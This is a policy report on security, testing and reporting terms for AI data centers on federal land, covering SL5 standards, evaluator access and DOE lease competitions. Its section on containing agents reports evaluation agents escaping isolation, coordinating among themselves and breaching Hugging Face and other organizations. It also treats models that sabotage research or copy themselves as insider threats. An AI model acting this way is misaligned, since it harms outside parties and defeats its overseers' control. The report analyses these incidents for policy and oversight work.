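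Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals, and their power use varies with what they are computing. A well-equipped spy can extract information from both. Governments call their protection of classified work against this TEMPEST. The SL5 draft extends it to AI data centers, using the intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive material.

Protected areas need a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, without windows unless a safety code requires them. Equipment inside can't use wireless connections, and separate power conditioning hides changes in electricity use. The racks that hold the most important models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across a wide range of frequencies. An inspector can measure this reduction.

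Every cooling pipe, air duct and power cable has to pass through the barrier without leaving a gap, and a large campus has many of them. It isn't clear that all of this is necessary. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a weaker specification would be enough for the racks, and they suggest that AI data centers may need their own version of the intelligence agencies' rules. The task force has started work on one. The final workshop agenda from NIST (2026) listed a talk by Luis Cosio on "AI705", an overlay for secure work areas and protection against emissions.

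### What a developer has to decide before construction

The table shows when each decision falls due, based mainly on the SL5 draft.

| Measure | When to decide | What can change later |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded walls, sealed openings and separate power conditioning | While designing the building | Very little without major reconstruction, though the owner may be able to add shielded racks |
| Entrances with two interlocking doors | While designing the building | Locks, sensors and alarms |
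| A separate enclave and hardened cable routes | While planning the layout and network | The exact cap on outgoing data |
| Chip security features | Before the chipmaker finishes its design | The owner can buy better chips at the next replacement, about every four years |
| Encryption devices between sites, two in a row from different suppliers | Before connecting the sites | The devices themselves |
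| Staff screening | Early enough to screen people before opening | The depth and frequency of checks |
| Two-person approval, signed software and logging | Before the weights arrive | Nearly everything |

The decisions at the top of the table are urgent for a federal bargain because they are hard to change once a site is built. Two-person approval can be added to a lease in its third year, but adding shielding at that point would mean rebuilding the site.

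A contract doesn't have to impose every restriction from the start, however. The task force wants companies to prepare so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A lease could do the same by requiring a building suitable for SL5 at the outset and delaying the restrictions on daily work until a model is dangerous enough to justify them. The developer would pay for construction early but could postpone most of the inconvenience. Someone would still have to decide when to impose the restrictions, and a company racing its competitors would have a strong reason to wait.

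### Cost and lost time

Thiergart and colleagues give no cost for an SL5 site, and Guo and Tomlinson give none for their recommendations, so a developer can't use either draft to compare the cost of security with the value of opening earlier. The SL5 draft does show where work would slow down.

Programmers could not write and try out code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would first have to be tested and signed. To ease this restriction, the draft lets researchers and AI models run experimental code in confined environments on the outer network. Repairs would also take more effort. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and in a protected area each repair would need two cleared people, or an escort for the technician.

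By IFP's figures, an H100 chip cost about $11,250 for each year of use. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips that lost 1% of its working time to security procedures would waste about $11 million a year. A late change to the building that delayed the whole cluster by one month would waste more than $90 million. These rough estimates suggest that developers could lose more from learning the requirements late than from slow repairs. They leave out the effect on research, which may cost a company more than idle chips do.

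### How close developers are

The companies describe their security in their own terms, which are hard to compare. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 standard to models above a certain level of risk. The standard is meant to provide strong protection against most attackers who try to steal weights, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop the most capable states. In 2024 Google DeepMind equated the first step above its ordinary controls with roughly RAND's third level (SL3), which suggests that its ordinary controls were then below SL3. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and Google DeepMind's is old.

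The SL5 Task Force expects that, without a change of course, companies will build AI systems that can automate AI research before they bring their security up to SL5. It most wants to protect these systems, because a thief could use them to develop even better ones.

RAND is more optimistic about data centers that only run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities of this kind for uses such as national security and emergency response. Engineers would divide the system into strictly separate parts, connect them with data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction), and mathematically prove that critical components behave as intended. RAND believes that builders could do this today with proven technologies.

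That differs from RAND's 2024 judgment that nobody could yet reach SL5, but the two are compatible. A site that only runs a finished model presumably doesn't need researchers to try new code on the weights, so its designers can forbid much more. RAND's proposal is therefore more useful to a government that wants a few secure places to use AI than to one negotiating over a huge training campus.

### The least secure copy

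A company can train a model in a high-security data center and then copy it to twenty ordinary ones to serve customers. A thief needs only one copy and will try the one that is easiest to steal. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to attack an AI company. The copies on researchers' laptops that the speaker in *Security* mentioned are an example.

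Securing one site does little to protect weights that are also stored at many others. Suppose a company keeps its weights at twenty sites, each with an independent 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 18%. Making one site perfectly secure lowers that only to about 17%. Real sites aren't equally vulnerable, and their risks aren't independent, but securing one site helps even less if a thief targets the weakest.

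A security condition therefore has to cover every site that holds the model. A lease could forbid the tenant to send a protected model to any site below the agreed standard. This would be expensive for a company that serves the same model to the public, because it would have to upgrade all its serving sites or offer customers a weaker model. It would be much easier for a company that kept its best model for internal research. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to do this more often once AI can automate that research.

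### Stopping thieves and containing AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or using websites. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

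These agents did harm without anyone stealing a model. Security against theft might not have stopped them, because an attack sends out far less data than stealing the weights does. With a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take months, but sending a one-megabyte malicious program would take ten seconds. Guards, shielding and staff screening would have made no difference to an agent that already had an internet connection.

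Some measures help against both states and misbehaving AI models. The SL5 draft's outer network has no external connections, for example, so an agent on it could not reach an outside company. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among a data center's possible insiders. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as an insider threat. They believe the defenses against such models overlap substantially with those against states, but they left measures specific to the models for later versions.

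The overlap ends when a company sells agents that work on the internet, because those agents need a connection. A government that wanted to prevent a repeat of what happened in July would need a separate term in the contract. The term could list the outside systems that agents may reach during training and evaluation, and require controls outside the model to block access to everything else. An inspector would have to test the settings for each kind of run, since an evaluation can be misconfigured even in a secure building. The AI company would have to accept this term, because the data center's landlord doesn't control how its tenant sets up an experiment.

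### Help that only the government can give

A company could do everything in its power and still not be secure against the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private screening is enough for SL5, because private investigators can use only the sources the law allows them. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or a new law to get the government's help.

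Equipment raises the same problem. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than FIPS 140-3, but only the government and its contractors can buy them. The Trusted Foundry program, which vets suppliers of microelectronics, is also closed to companies that don't work for the government.

IFP wanted intelligence agencies to use their greater knowledge of foreign spying attempts to draw up a counterintelligence plan for AI data centers. Its proposed test attacks would draw on agencies such as the NSA and the FBI, which know methods that private testing firms don't. IFP also wanted national laboratories and defense research agencies to work on better protection for AI chips. This work could eventually fill some of the gaps in the SL5 draft.

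The government has no standing arrangement for providing much of this help. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that data centers lack the critical-infrastructure designation that triggers federal coordination. A security lease could provide some of the help directly, but it would have to bind the government as well as the tenant. If the tenant may open a protected area only with cleared staff, and the government takes an extra year to clear them, the tenant loses the time the bargain was supposed to save. The contract should set a deadline for the government's checks and specify what the tenant may do if the government misses it.

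## What the government could ask: access for testing, and reporting

Even if a model is secure against theft, the government needs testing to learn what it can do. The January 2025 order left the terms of that testing to a memorandum that no company signed. Since then, federal agencies and outside researchers have gained considerable access to frontier models without offering power in return. A deal over power should include testing terms only if they would add to that access.

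### What "access" can mean

Testers' access can range from typing questions into a finished chatbot to reading the records of its training. An agreement has to settle which version of the model testers get, at what stage they get it, whether it has its safeguards, how long they have access, and who learns the results.

A test of the finished version shows what customers will get, but it may come too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also use new models internally, often long before they release them. And many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place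 where a model runs, which a tester can't judge from the model alone. Apollo hoped to be hired for the deeper work it recommends, but the break-in supports its point about timing.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers. Testing a model with these safeguards on shows how well they work, while testing it with them off shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. The second test matters more to a government worried about theft, because a thief can retrain a stolen model to stop refusing.

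### CAISI and the order of June 2026

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no consequence for poor results.

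On June 2, 2026, President Trump created a separate arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators who would use them to strengthen their defenses. The 30 days are counted back from that release, which comes before the public release that news reports often cite. The order states that nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

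The period was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The administration reportedly also considered mandatory reviews but dropped them. Roll Call (2026) quoted Trump as saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

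The White House has not published the resulting framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on it, reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and doesn't clearly define which of them are advanced or risky enough to count. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security storage, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, which Apollo considers too late.

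The framework is voluntary, but the government has other ways to put pressure on a company. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market, and then worked with the company on stronger security before they returned. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A leading developer therefore has strong reasons to cooperate even if it needs no help with power.

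### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company asked for land or permits in return.

According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic withholds some safety information from the public because it would help malicious actors or competitors, but lets evaluators see much of it and publish their conclusions. It began with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (Reuters, via NDTV). They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto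 their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less access. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organizations. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to and can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but not because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers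 to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | How long | Who learns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
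| CAISI agreements | Models before and after release, often without full safeguards | No fixed period announced | CAISI, experts from other agencies, and the developer |
| June 2026 framework | Closed models close to release | Up to 30 days | Officials from several agencies |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what an internal risk team sees | Ongoing since October 2026 | The public, apart from narrow redactions |
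| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and training records, for agreed questions | Four months | The public, through two reports that OpenAI may ask to redact |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended | Six weeks | OpenAI and the public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the last of these.

Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But unlike a bank, which can't choose its regulator, Anthropic chose both METR and the consulting firm Accenture. It pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has called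 for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

### What a lease could add

The most obvious gain is that a lease could require access for as long as the company stays at the site, whereas a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when a test becomes inconvenient. The lease could also let the government choose the evaluators, and it could specify what happens after a bad result. For example, the company might have to fix the problem and repeat the test before release. None of the arrangements in the table is known to include such a term, and developers would probably resist it more than the testing itself.

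A lease could also cover models that the June framework leaves out. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so an open model needs testing before release even more than a closed one. A model that a company keeps for its own research may never have a release date from which to count 30 days. For such a model, the lease could require a test at a set point in training, or before the company's staff begin to use it widely.

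All of these terms could go into any contract with an AI company. Tying them to a data center creates a separate problem, because a company can move a model from one data center to another.

### One model at three sites

Suppose a company leases federal land in Nevada and trains a large model there for four months. It sends the weights to its own campus in Ohio for fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks, here writing software and operating a computer. It then serves the model to customers from a rented data center in Virginia.

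If the government tests only the model in Nevada, it tests a version that customers never use and that hasn't yet been trained to act as an agent. The test could miss hacking skills that the model acquires in Ohio, and it wouldn't cover the filters that protect customers in Virginia.

The testing clause of the January 2025 order, as published in the Federal Register, covered any model that a company built, changed, ran or kept at the site, and any model it handled as part of its work there. The Nevada version clearly qualifies. The company could argue that the Ohio version is a new model because its weights are different and never returned to Nevada. The government would reply that it is the same model with some changes. The order didn't specify when a modified model counts as a new one.

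The clause also covers too much. It applies even to a small free model that a startup runs on a few rented servers in Nevada. The government would need a capability threshold to avoid spending its testers' time on models that pose no risk.

A lease could solve the Ohio problem by covering any model trained even partly at the leased site, and every model derived from it, wherever the company keeps them. But the company could still train its most sensitive model in Ohio and use the Nevada site to serve older models to customers. That would free up computing power in Ohio, so federal help would speed up the sensitive model without bringing it under the lease.

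Only a duty tied to the company closes this gap. As long as the company used the Nevada site, it would have to offer every model above the threshold for testing, including those it never trained or ran there. This is a much larger commitment. A company that got 60% of its computing power from Nevada might agree, but one that got only 5% there would probably build elsewhere rather than give access to all its models in exchange for one site's permits.

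A company-wide duty also needs the AI company's signature, because a landlord like Crusoe can't sign for it. The lease could instead bar frontier developers that don't have a current CAISI agreement. The five developers that already have one would lose very little, and the government would gain little from them except that they would have a reason not to withdraw from their agreements. The rule would do more to bring in developers that don't have an agreement.

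Some duties apply to the site itself. Inspectors can check locks, count chips and read power meters there, and what they find doesn't change when a developer moves a model to a data center in another state.

### Four kinds of report

Reporting is less of a burden on a company than testing, but only if the company itself holds the information. The federal government can also leave out anything companies must already report under state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, which drafters of a federal reporting term should check for overlap.

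**Investors.** The January 2025 order called for reports on who finances both the data centers and the AI models running in them. A data center's owner may not know who invested in its tenant, so each company would have to file its own report. California's law doesn't require a list of investors, so requiring one in a lease could give the government new information, particularly where foreign funds have invested in a project.

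**Security incidents.** California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Requiring the same reports in a federal lease would add little, except that the federal government would also receive them.

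However, the California definition counts the theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that quietly copied a model would probably cause neither, at least at first. So the government should use the lease to ask for reports of any theft of weights, and of serious attempts, including at the company's other sites. The building's operator should report break-ins and tampering, and the AI company should report misuse of its accounts and copies.

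States can also act on incidents without a lease. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

**Computing capacity.** A site's operator knows how many chips it has installed, and an inspector can compare that number with the site's electricity use. President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. California doesn't require this. Outsiders such as Epoch AI can already estimate the size of large campuses, so reporting would mainly give the government more accurate figures and earlier notice of new chips, rather than reveal unknown sites.

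**Large training runs.** The 2023 order also required reports on plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the reporting threshold could perform that many in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about a month at 40% of that speed. California uses the same figure to define a frontier model, but developers there don't have to announce a run before starting it. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally.

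Advance notice of a training run would therefore be new, and it would help CAISI schedule its tests. The AI company should be the one to give notice. If it split one run equally among five sites, each operator would see only a fifth of the run, and that share might fall below a threshold applied to each site separately.

### Delay, secrecy and leaks

Developers object to delay because a month's wait can let a rival release first. The delay also recurs with each new model, whereas a faster permit saves time once per site. But the government's review and the company's own checks can run at the same time. If the company needs 20 days for its checks, a 30-day review that starts on the same day adds only ten days. Testing checkpoints earlier in training could reduce the wait further, though the final version would still need a shorter check.

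Secret rules are a separate problem. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Fortune (2026) reports that smaller labs and labs that publish their models' weights worry the government's reviews will favor a few large companies with "government-approved" closed models. A lease competition would improve on this if the government published the testing terms for all applicants. It could still keep the test questions classified, since developers could train their models to do well on questions they knew.

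The fear of leaks is harder to answer. Lawyers writing for Mondaq advised developers to find out what they would have to share under the June order, who would receive it, and how the government would protect weights and trade secrets. An agency that takes its own copy of a model gives thieves another target, and a copy without safeguards is the most dangerous kind to lose. Trade secrets cause disputes even when the weights stay with the company, because an evaluator may need details of how the company trained the model to judge its risks. Redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge, as at Anthropic, are a reasonable compromise for published reports, but they don't help when the company withholds the information from the evaluator.

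The government can avoid most of the added risk to the weights by testing models where they already are. A secure data center could include a room where cleared evaluators work on the company's computers and take out only their results. In the Nevada example, that would protect the model during its first four months, but the evaluators would need the same arrangement in Ohio after the company moved the model there.

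## Policy since July 2025: faster permits and separate high-security data centers

On July 23, 2025, the day President Trump revoked the January order, the White House (2025) published *America's AI Action Plan*, a set of recommendations to federal agencies. The plan recommends approving data centers faster and, separately, building high-security data centers for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The White House did not make faster permits depend on meeting the high-security standards, though the headings of both recommendations mention security.

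### Faster permits and foreign technology

The recommendation on permits covers chip factories and power plants as well as data centers. The White House wanted new categorical exclusions for data centers, and FAST-41 coverage for every eligible data center project. It also suggested exploring a nationwide permit for work in rivers and wetlands. The permit would cover sites as large as a modern AI data center, and builders could use it without notifying the government first. Agencies with a lot of land would look for sites for data centers and their power plants. EO 14318, signed the same day, turned much of this into instructions.

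The White House promised to do all this "while Guaranteeing Security." The recommendation addresses the risk that foreign adversaries could insert parts or software into American AI infrastructure, not whether builders protect their models. Under the plan, AI computing in the United States would run on American products, and the energy and telecommunications systems behind it would contain no software or relevant hardware from adversaries.

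A ban like this could keep out a battery control system that a foreign government can switch off remotely. It could also prevent some thefts of model weights, such as those through a network device with a backdoor. But a hacker with an employee's password, or a researcher with a portable drive, could still steal a model from a data center built with American equipment. The White House didn't specify whether an agency should refuse a permit to a project that used banned technology.

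### High-security data centers for the government

The White House expected agencies to use AI with some of their most sensitive data. It therefore wanted the data centers running it to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors," which is close to RAND's description of SL5. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would write new technical standards with help from industry and federally funded research centers. Agencies would also use classified computing systems more.

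These standards are for data centers that serve the military and the intelligence agencies. They don't cover a commercial campus where a company trains its newest model, even if the company later sends a copy to a classified site. The White House was also writing about places where agencies use models, so the standards may not work well for a training campus.

A third recommendation, in another part of the plan, addresses the theft of commercial models more directly. The Defense and Homeland Security Departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies would work with leading American developers to help them guard against hackers and dishonest insiders. IFP and the SL5 Task Force had asked for this kind of government help. The White House offered it without asking for anything in return or linking it to permits or land. The plan therefore contains both parts of the exchange IFP proposed, but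 as separate policies.

The administration did not object to conditions in general. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan by researchers from the Center for a New American Security, reproduces two recommendations that attach conditions to federal money. Agencies with AI-related funding would consider a state's AI laws and give less where those laws might make the funding less effective. The government would also buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias." Vivek Chilukuri, one of the researchers, thought the state funding rule was meant to have a similar effect to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress had just rejected.

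The administration did object to some conditions it had inherited, and wanted to remove "all extraneous policy requirements" from CHIPS Act grants to chip factories. IFP had cited that program as a precedent for security terms. The White House didn't list which requirements it meant, so it's unclear whether it would have dropped the security terms. But its objection suggests that officials would be more open to a short list of conditions than to one as long as the January 2025 order's.

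The plan would also have the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies and operators of computing infrastructure that give it priority access to their computers in a national emergency. The White House presented these agreements as separate from leases of military land, though a lease would be an obvious place to include such a promise.

### What agencies did in the following year

Agencies moved faster on permits than on security standards. EO 14318 took effect immediately, and by February 2026 the Permitting Council was putting power plants, transmission lines and data centers on shared timetables. The administration also acted on foreign technology with an August 2026 order that lets the Energy Department block risky foreign purchases of grid equipment. The order takes the same approach as the plan's ban.

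Work on the standards took longer. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January hearing with White House science director Michael Kratsios, reports follow-up on several of the plan's research recommendations. For example, the National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. But the committee only restated the recommendation for high-security data centers, which it understood as a way to protect "sensitive government AI workloads."

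NIST released its draft analysis in July 2026, a year after the plan, so an agency negotiating a lease that summer could not yet cite a finished federal standard for AI data centers.

Permitting has moved faster than security standards partly because a president can issue a single order telling agencies to prioritize data centers, while engineers have to agree on what a standard should require.

### Four sites owned by the Energy Department

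Leasing out its land gives the government a better chance to set terms than issuing permits does, because it can write the terms into the lease. On July 24, 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its 16 candidate sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. It hoped to select private partners by the end of the year.

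All four sites have a nuclear history. The law firm Perkins Coie's comparison of the four competitions, *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, describes the choice of sites as an attempt to revive the nuclear industry by giving it AI companies as customers.

| Site | Land | Power | Proposals due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 44,000 acres marked for rapid development | Land that the department has already studied for new reactors | November 7, 2025 |
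| Oak Ridge | About 245 acres in two areas | High-voltage lines of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility | December 1, 2025 |
| Savannah River | 3,103 acres, of which the department expected to lease 250 to 450 | Four smaller power lines, a 20 MW plant that burns biomass, and solar plants under development | January 9, 2026 |
| Paducah | About 785 acres | Room for up to 3 GW of new generation | January 30, 2026 |

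The Idaho competition opened first, on September 8. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* gives a larger figure for the land there, up to 100,000 acres. That land includes the site where NuScale had planned to build its small reactors before the deal with the Utah utilities collapsed. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the department expected to announce its choice on December 19 and wanted projects that were viable without direct government funding.

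The department runs these competitions under old laws. The Atomic Energy Act lets it lease land to private companies. At Paducah it can also use the Hall Amendment, a provision of the defense authorization law for 1994 that lets it lease property at sites it is closing or reorganizing. Both laws let it set many of the terms.

### From selection to operation

News reports can make these projects sound further along than they are, partly because officials use "selected" in different ways. In the Oak Ridge competition, a "Selectee" is a company that has signed a binding lease, while selection at Savannah River only gave a company the right to negotiate one.

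Under the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which set the rules for Oak Ridge, officials rank the proposals and invite one or more companies to negotiate. The two sides agree on a nonbinding list of terms and then write the lease. The department wanted to finish these talks by about March 1, 2026, 90 days after the deadline for proposals, though it could extend them.

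Even a signed lease doesn't always allow construction. The department can sign before the NEPA review is over, provided the lease ends if the department decides against the project. Until that decision, the company can usually apply for permits and pay for engineering studies, but it can't build or disturb the ground.

According to Perkins Coie, the department expects a data center to need 6 to 18 months of preparation and then one to two years of construction. A company that signed a lease in January 2027 would open its data center between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The department had originally aimed for the end of 2027.

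The competitions have used up some of the time that federal land was supposed to save. At Savannah River, the department took more than fifteen months after publishing the 16 candidate sites to choose a company to negotiate with. A company with a good private site had little reason to wait for the department.

Perkins Coie doesn't expect the permits to go much faster either. The terms of the competitions don't appear to include large exemptions from federal review, and the firm calls the extent of the government's fast-tracking "a critical unanswered question." It also considers grid access the biggest weakness of projects that plan large power plants.

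### What a tenant gets at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, the department offers the land as it is. The tenant pays to prepare the land, bring in utilities and arrange a grid connection. The tenant needs the department's permission to connect to any power equipment the department owns. When the lease ends, the tenant must restore the land and remove whatever the department doesn't want to keep.

Each of the two areas could still save a developer some time. Local zoning rules don't apply in the area next to the national laboratory, so developers there avoid an obstacle that federal permits can't remove. In the other area, the department expects developers to follow the city's rules for industrial land. But a 2011 environmental study already covers a range of industrial uses there, and a project that fits within it may not need a new review.

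More than half of the second area is the site of K-25, a mile-long building where the government enriched uranium during the Second World War. A defense authorization law made the site part of a national park. The department gave applicants more specific guidance on commemorating K-25 than on protecting an AI model. Anyone who builds on the site will probably have to use a design that conveys the size of the old building, and the department, the state's preservation office and other parties to a 2012 agreement would have to approve the design.

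A tenant could also apply for a federal loan, which might cover up to 80% of a project's eligible costs. But the law restricts lending when a project benefits from certain other federal support, and the department warned that land at a below-market rent could count as such support. In a future bargain, the government might therefore be unable to offer both cheap land and a cheap loan in return for expensive security.

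### What Oak Ridge asks in return

| Subject | What the department asks |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A plan covering cyber, physical, supply chain and other risks, which the department refines with the chosen company |
| Ownership | A company organized in the United States, with majority American ownership and control |
| Foreign connections | Disclosures for project participants, with updates within 15 business days of learning of a change |
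| Foreign equipment | Possibly, advance notice of changes that bring in certain equipment or software from countries of concern |
| Model weights | No specific protection |
| Model testing | No access for CAISI or other evaluators |
| Reporting | The disclosures above, with other reports to be settled in the final lease |

The Department of Energy made this list as a starting point and reserved the right to add requirements, so the final lease could include more requirements than the table.

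The cybersecurity plan is the closest thing to a duty to protect models. It must address security risks "associated with the Project," which could include the theft of model weights if the department insists on it. The department would base the final plan on existing standards and adapt it to the tenant's activities and the site's needs, but it didn't name the standards or specify which attackers the site should be able to stop. The Foundation for American Innovation has found that the most widely used older standards are inadequate for AI training, so a plan that followed them might still leave the weights exposed.

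The department described the lease as a real estate transaction and noted that federal purchasing rules don't apply. A company that sells computing services to the government usually has to accept security clauses in its contract. Those clauses wouldn't automatically apply to a tenant at Oak Ridge, so the department would have to negotiate each one.

**Foreign ownership.** The department was much more exact about who could take part. It bars companies on several federal lists, including Chinese military companies that the Defense Department names under a defense authorization law. Officials check for foreign influence before choosing a company and throughout the lease. They can require a person or company to leave the project, or end the lease if they can't reduce a serious risk, and the tenant can't appeal their decision.

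A foreign fund that passed the review could still own any stake under 50% in a tenant. The January 2025 order had also left the government to judge investors case by case, so this part of the older policy has largely survived, though in a different form.

The department may also require advance notice when a tenant or its partners add directors, borrow from an entity in a country of concern, or license technology to one. If an AI company were a partner, the licensing rule could cover a deal to supply a model to a Chinese firm. The notice requirement applies to business deals the company knows about, so it wouldn't help against a foreign intelligence service that stole the model.

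**Testing and reporting.** The department asked applicants who would use the data center and for how long, so it should know which AI company is involved, if there is one yet. But it didn't ask that company to offer its models for testing, announce large training runs or report stolen weights. These omissions would matter most if the tenant rented its computers to a developer without a CAISI agreement.

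### How much security counts in the competition

The department scores proposals on five factors. Two of them, the applicant's finances and the rent and other benefits offered to the government, count for more than the other three combined. The project plan and the general description of the project tie for the lowest rank, and the security plan is one of 17 parts of the project plan. When scoring experience, officials also consider whether the applicant understands the site's security requirements and is willing to follow them.

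The department can reject any proposal that carries an unacceptable risk, which could rule out a company with very poor security, but very good security probably wouldn't win a company the site. Under this scoring, a company that offers ordinary security and a much higher rent has an advantage over one that offers a building designed for SL5, and it also saves the cost of the shielding. To use the competition to improve security, the department would have to score the security plan separately or require a high level of security from every company.

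The notices for the other sites also emphasize money and readiness. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, planned to judge proposals for Savannah River on technology, finances and plans for obtaining permits. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) lists the same three criteria for Paducah. Both notices are short summaries, and the full terms could include a security plan like Oak Ridge's.

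In return for its land, the department is asking mostly for rent, but it would also like computing power. Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects to need more computing capacity from as early as October 2028, and applicants could include some of that capacity, or access for researchers, in their offers.

### Enforcing the terms

Unlike the January 2025 order, the Oak Ridge terms include a penalty. The department can end a lease over a security risk that the tenant can't sufficiently reduce. The tenant might then have to demolish a data center worth billions of dollars and restore the land at its own expense.

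The penalty is so severe that the department would hesitate to use it for anything less than a disaster. Lenders will also worry about it, since they would have financed the building. Smaller penalties would be more credible, such as a higher rent until the tenant fixes a problem, or a temporary ban on bringing new models to the site.

The department can also demand more protection during the lease, which is useful because a data center may operate there for ten years or more and attackers will improve in that time. But the department would have to settle any requirement for shielded walls while it negotiates the lease.

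Another lease term could interfere with strong security by letting the department enter the property at reasonable times, and in an emergency at any time without notice. Inspectors would want this right, but the SL5 draft allows only specially screened people to enter the protected areas without an escort. A lease for a high-security site would need to reconcile the two, for example by having the tenant and the department agree in advance on a list of screened officials.

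When the Air Force began offering military land in October 2025, EO 14318 already required that a data center not compromise the security of the base. This condition also protects the government's property, and it includes no requirement to protect the models inside the data center. A base's guards and fences could make it harder for outsiders to reach the building, but they wouldn't stop a theft over the internet.

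### Savannah River and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

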